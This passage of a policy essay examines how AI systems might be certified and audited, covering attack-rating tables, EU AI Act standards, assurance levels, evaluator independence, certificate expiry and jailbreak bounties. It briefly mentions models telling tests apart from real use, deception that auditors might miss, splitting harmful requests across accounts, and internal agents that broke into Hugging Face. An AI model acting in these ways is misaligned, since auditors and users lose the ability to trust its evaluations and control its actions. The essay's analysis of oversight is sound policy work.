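The British Standards Institution's *ISO/IEC NP 25959* describes a points table for rating attacks on deep learning, but the proposed table is narrower than the project's title suggests. It covers attacks on image recognition in products such as driverless cars and surveillance cameras. People in other fields may borrow it, but it is not a scheme for certifying AI in general. It would adapt the Common Criteria's five factors so that evaluators could consider whether an attacker has to see inside the model, how much computing the attack takes and how many attempts it needs.

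The proposers want the points table partly because laboratories must search public sources for known attacks. Between 2022 and 2024, researchers published about 2,750 papers with "adversarial attacks" in the title, compared with 57 for "buffer overflow". At 15 minutes a paper, reading them all would take one evaluator almost 700 hours, or more than four months of full-time work. The table would let the laboratory set aside attacks that are too hard for the attacker it has to consider. For an app that recognises pictures for personal use, the laboratory would ignore attacks that require inside knowledge or training another model. For a driverless car, it would assume an attacker who knows everything about the model and its defences.

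This would save a lot of time, but a difficult attack can become easy once somebody automates it, as in the firewall example. A laboratory that filters papers by difficulty would have to repeat the filtering often.

The table isn't ready. ISS's *ISO/IEC WD 25959* (2026), an entry in Serbia's standards catalogue, records a working draft in February 2026. In its *WG3 Recommendation* (2026), ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 asked experts for more attack scenarios by May. Seira Hidano of KDDI Research, one of the project's editors, said in an October talk that the editors were still developing scenarios and that a trial of the scores on a sample product was only a possible future project (ICCC, *Evaluation of AI-Based Technology*, 2026). The talk also covered language models and agents, so the scope may widen.

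### Europe's legal duties and late standards

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to withstand errors, faults and attempts by outsiders to alter their behaviour. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing the technical details.

CEN and CENELEC's draft for the security part, *prEN 18282* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026. It covers poisoned training data, poisoned ready-made components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidential information, and flaws in the model. For each of these, according to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18282*, developers would take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks where appropriate. The draft also has requirements on when to test, how much to assume the attacker knows, and what counts as an acceptable result. Its chapter on measures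 is about 12 pages long, and no more than about one page covers threats specific to generative models, including language models.

A developer that follows a finished standard is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act, but the standards are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, reports that the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard, on quality management. Lawmakers therefore postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. The Council gave the changes final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

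Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate duties. The European Commission has not yet requested standards for these models and refers developers to a voluntary code of practice, which doesn't give the same presumption.

### Auditing the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most ambitious proposal, which is to audit companies rather than products. Independent auditors would check the safety and security claims of the companies with the most advanced models. They would examine the models a company uses only internally, its computers, and how its managers decide on releases. The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

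| Level | Length | Main evidence | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Tests of one system from outside, and the company's own statements | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Repeats of the company's tests, internal records, staff interviews | Problems in parts they didn't sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
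| AAL-3 | Several years | Full access to models, and continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

A higher AAL means that the auditor takes less on trust from the company, whereas a higher EAL means more evidence about the product, most of it from the vendor. At AAL-4, the adaptive adversary includes the company. Brundage and colleagues have in mind agreements between countries such as the United States and China, in which neither side would accept the other's word.

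The proposal recommends AAL-1 for advanced AI generally and AAL-2 soon for the leading developers, and it describes the two highest levels as infeasible at present. METR's October review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment would probably fall short of AAL-2, because it relied on the company's internal report and auditors at that level are supposed to gather most of their evidence themselves. Several contributors to the proposal work for METR and other organisations that evaluate models, so they have an interest in more auditing. The proposal is easier to trust because it openly lists what each level would miss.

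### Stating the scope and the attacker

The certificates for Windows 2000 and the IBM 4758 were accurate, but many customers relied on things the certificates did not cover. An AI certificate would have more to specify. A model's risk depends on its standing instructions, its filters and the tools it may use, and Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer can change all of these while keeping the same model. An audit can also examine a company's best-behaved product and miss an internal version with fewer safeguards. The certificate should therefore name the whole configuration, the harm it covers, and the attacker's skill, time and access.

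In the paper's sample conclusion for AAL-1, auditors spend three weeks testing a system from outside and find no evidence that it can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. Even this example, which gives the time, the access and the task, leaves out the testers' skill, which can affect the result as much as the model does.

A vendor can also use a precise scope to leave out the weak part of a product, as some card vendors did when they narrowed a certificate instead of fixing a flaw. A general-purpose model has so many uses that its developer could list hundreds and still omit the one that goes wrong. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope as they work. This helps prevent omissions but makes audits harder to compare, which is the problem collaborative profiles were meant to solve. A reasonable compromise is for someone other than the developer to write a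 minimum scope that the auditor can extend, though this won't help buyers who look only at the assurance level.

### Choosing and paying the evaluator

Vendors that choose their own laboratory can look for a lenient one, and Lerner and Tirole's model shows when they benefit from doing so. In a more extreme case, American aircraft regulators had delegated so much of their work that Boeing itself certified 96% of the parts of the 737 MAX. In internal surveys described by Brundage and colleagues, 39% of the employees reported undue pressure from managers. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people.

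AI auditors would also find it harder to stay independent because few companies build the most advanced models. Financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to their independence if it provides more than 10% or 15% of their income. An AI auditor would need at least seven equally large clients to keep each one below 15%, and there may not be that many leading developers. The auditor could take on other work, but would still notice the loss of a large client.

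Insurers, regulators or an industry-wide levy could pay instead. Brundage and colleagues require an independent source of payment from AAL-3 upwards, but they found little evidence on which arrangement works best and don't recommend one.

The relying party is hard to identify, though. A bank that buys a chip for its cards knows what it could lose, whereas someone harmed by a criminal's use of a model may never have heard of the developer. An insurer is a plausible substitute because it would pay for some of the damage. However, some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies, and an insurer has little reason to measure a risk it has excluded. Governments have a broader interest in preventing harm, but they struggle to match private-sector salaries, and the NSA's evaluations were slow. The European Commission plans to launch a call to establish an EU evaluation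 capacity for AI models, according to its *AI and Cyber Action plan factsheet* (2026).

Even if someone else paid the evaluator, the developer would also still control access to the model. An evaluator that publishes an unwelcome result may not get access to the next version. METR's investigators admitted that a similar concern had affected parts of their report on OpenAI's agents. A legal right of access would probably protect an evaluator's independence more than a change of funder would.

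### Certificates that expire with the model

A five-year certificate can remain valid after the product has changed and attacks have advanced beyond those the laboratory considered. AI models change faster than most certified products. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. A laboratory that started evaluating Fable 5 on the day of its release would have had five months to finish before Fable 5.2 came out.

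| Length of evaluation | Result available | Time left before Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | 30 June 2026 | 19 weeks |
| Three months | 9 September 2026 | Two months |
| Twelve months | 9 June 2027 | None; Fable 5.2 has been out for seven months |

If Anthropic kept releasing a new version every five months, another would follow in April 2027, and a 12-month evaluation of Fable 5 would finish after two newer versions had come out. The certificate would still help customers who had stayed with Fable 5, if the company continued to offer it. But anyone choosing a model in June 2027 would learn little from it about the current version, because retraining can change behaviour that the laboratory tested.

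The shorter evaluations fit between releases, and the laboratory could finish before the release date if it received the final model early enough. At 2.4 releases a year, an AAL-1 audit of each would cost about $0.7 million to $1.4 million annually, and AAL-2 would cost at least $2.4 million. Companies that can afford to train such models can pay this. Skilled people are harder to find than money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluations of advanced AI. Evaluators could use AI to get more done, though *AI Cybersecurity Evaluation*, an ICCC panel outline, mentions that they might lose some of their skills.

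Some checks don't need to be repeated every five months. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking a company's management and security once or twice a year, reviewing each major release as it happens, and monitoring the public service automatically and continuously. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and the safety settings, and would lapse or drop to a lower level if any of them changed materially.

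Nobody has agreed on how much a model must change to have changed "materially", though accountants have such thresholds for errors. If every adjustment ends the certificate, a developer may put off repairing a filter in order to keep it, just as owners of certified firewalls had a reason to delay patches. If only replacing the model ends it, the developer can relax the filters and stay certified. Withdrawing a certificate suddenly can also cause harm, for instance if a hospital may use only certified models and has no other way to process its letters that day. The EUCC handles this by suspending a certificate while the vendor works on a repair, and AI schemes could do the same.

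Automatic expiry has a clear advantage over withdrawal because the certifier doesn't have to confront a customer, which Visa was unwilling to do over the PIN terminals, and the developer has to produce new evidence to regain the certificate. For AI models, a limit of a few months is easier to justify than a longer one.

### Approving changes as well as versions

Frequent releases also strengthen the case for examining how a company makes changes. An auditor could check who may approve a new filter or set of instructions, which tests the company then repeats, and how quickly it can restore the previous version. At AAL-2, auditors would confirm that the company had followed its own release procedure for a particular model. European lawmakers are also moving towards examining how organisations work. The first finished standard under the AI Act concerns quality management, and in January 2026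 the Commission proposed extending cybersecurity certification from products to an organisation's overall security, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026).

A developer's procedures are evidence of a good product only if engineers know which procedures lead to good products. Software engineers know that a thorough review removes many bugs, but no one has shown that any training procedure reliably produces a model that resists determined attackers. A developer could follow its quality manual exactly, run tests that the model can distinguish from real use, keep complete records, and still release a dangerous model.

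This objection applies more to some parts of the process than to others. Auditors know roughly what good protection of a model's weights looks like, and they can check whether a company records its changes and can reverse them. Certifying these procedures would be useful, but the certificate should not imply anything about how the model answers. Somebody still has to test that by attacking each important version.

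### Paying people to attack after release

Outside researchers found the ROCA, Minerva and EUCLEAK vulnerabilities in products that laboratories had already passed. NASA's reviewers earned a bonus for each bug they found, so they had a reason to keep looking. An AI developer could likewise pay outsiders who get past its safeguards. It would also have to promise not to sue them or close their accounts, because testing a safeguard often breaks a service's terms of use. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for such research, with conditions that exclude careless or dangerous work.

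Bonuses make most sense when each report leads to a repair. Fixing a buffer overflow removes that flaw, but training a model to refuse one jailbreak may leave thousands of similar ones. The developer could pay for years without making the model much safer, while criminals learned from each published method. Some tests are also dangerous in themselves. For example, a researcher has to obtain working instructions for a biological weapon to prove that a jailbreak produces them.

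These are good reasons to keep some reports confidential and to let governments handle the most dangerous subjects. They are weaker reasons to oppose rewards in general, because a reward also measures how hard an attack is. Suppose a certificate claims that experts would need a month to get past a safeguard. If a $20,000 prize brings in a working method within a day, the claim is wrong, and anyone can see that without access to the company's files. A successful attack of this kind could also be one of the conditions that end a certificate. A prize that nobody wins is less informative, since skilled attackers may have better-paid work.

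Outsiders can attack only the systems they can reach. They could not have tested the internal agents that broke into Hugging Face, so rewards for outsiders would have to supplement audits of the company.

### Hosted models and released weights

Most certified products leave the vendor's control when customers buy them, but a hosted model stays on computers that the developer runs or rents. This makes several of the older problems easier to handle. Infineon could not replace the faulty library in YubiKeys that people already owned, whereas a developer can repair a hosted model for all its users at once or switch it off.

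Attackers also have less privacy when the target is a hosted AI model. Thomas Roche could practise on smartcards in a laboratory without Infineon knowing. An attacker practising on a hosted model has to send attempts to the developer, who can look for suspicious patterns and close the account. This protection is incomplete, because attackers have split harmful tasks into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts.

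Repairing a hosted model also reveals less to attackers than patching software that users install themselves. The ICCC paper *A New Way (Undiscovered) to Evaluate, Certify and Maintain Products*, by two officials of Italy's cybersecurity agency, warns that attackers can use AI to compare a program before and after a patch and find vulnerabilities within minutes. This endangers everyone who hasn't installed the patch. Users of a hosted model all get the repair at the same time, and attackers don't have the two versions to compare.

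There are also few leading AI developers. The official catalogue of Common Criteria certificates lists thousands of products, but a government agency could follow a handful of AI companies with staff who know each one well.

Because the developer controls a hosted model centrally, customers have no copy of it and can't easily tell whether today's model is the certified one. A smartcard in a drawer, by contrast, stays the same as when the laboratory tested it. Developers often change their systems without telling outside evaluators first. Brundage and colleagues describe an early tool, stampr-AI, that sends requests to a hosted model and checks whether the statistical "fingerprint" of its answers has changed. A new fingerprint shows that something has changed but not whether the change matters, and a change to a rarely used safeguard might not affect the fingerprint.

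None of the advantages apply once a developer has publicly released a model's weights. The developer can't recall the copies, monitor how people use them or force anyone to install a safer version, and users can retrain a copy to remove its safeguards. Evaluators should therefore assume an attacker who has the complete model and unlimited time. Because no one can correct a mistake after release, the examination beforehand matters more than it does for a hosted model. Anyone who steals a hosted model's weights has the same freedom, so a hosted model's certificate also depends on how well the company guards them.

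### Whether a faulty certificate is better than none

Certification has caught real problems despite its faults, as both officials and vendors told GAO. Brundage and colleagues argue that AI gets less outside scrutiny than consumer goods or food, and that the alternative to outside review is often a company checking its own work. Even an AAL-1 audit could reveal that a safeguard is missing or doesn't work as described. Published reports also help later critics. NinjaLab used certification reports to find the card on which it developed the Titan attack.

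ICCC's *Rethinking the Common Criteria Certifications in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2026), by Mirko Malacario of Italy's cybersecurity agency, recommends adapting certification to AI instead of replacing it. Laboratories already have rules on confidentiality, records and supervision, which a new scheme would have to develop from scratch.

The first argument against certifying AI systems is that buyers may rely too much on a certificate. Suppose an audit leads to repairs that halve the chance that a model makes a harmful mistake in any one task. If a company then trusts the model with three times as many tasks, the expected number of harmful mistakes rises by half, even though the model has improved. Nobody has measured how much AI certificates would change buyers' behavior, but Edelman's study of trust seals and the Windows 2000 certificate suggest that people read more into such labels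 than the evidence supports.

Certificates also affect who bears the loss. Brundage and colleagues count it as a benefit that a favourable audit could help a company defend itself in court and suggest that someone else, such as the user, was to blame. British banks similarly used the certification of their terminals against customers who reported fraud. A developer that is not at fault should be able to use its audit in its defence, but an audit could also protect a developer whose auditors examined the wrong things.

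The presumption in the AI Act raises a similar concern, especially if the standards behind it are rushed. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted an exceptional procedure that skips the final vote on AI standards if the consultation goes well and leaves the comments for the next version. A developer could therefore gain legal protection by following a standard with known, uncorrected weaknesses. Outsiders also have trouble following how the standards are developed. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission in November to address this (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

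On balance, certificates are worth having for claims that an evaluator can check and a buyer can act on, such as whether a mediator blocks unlisted payments or whether a company can detect the theft of its model weights. A general certificate that a model is safe would probably do more harm than good, because evaluators can't yet support that claim and buyers would rely on it more than on any other. A developer that cites a certificate in a dispute should have to give the other side's experts the full report, which bank customers often could not get in their disputes.
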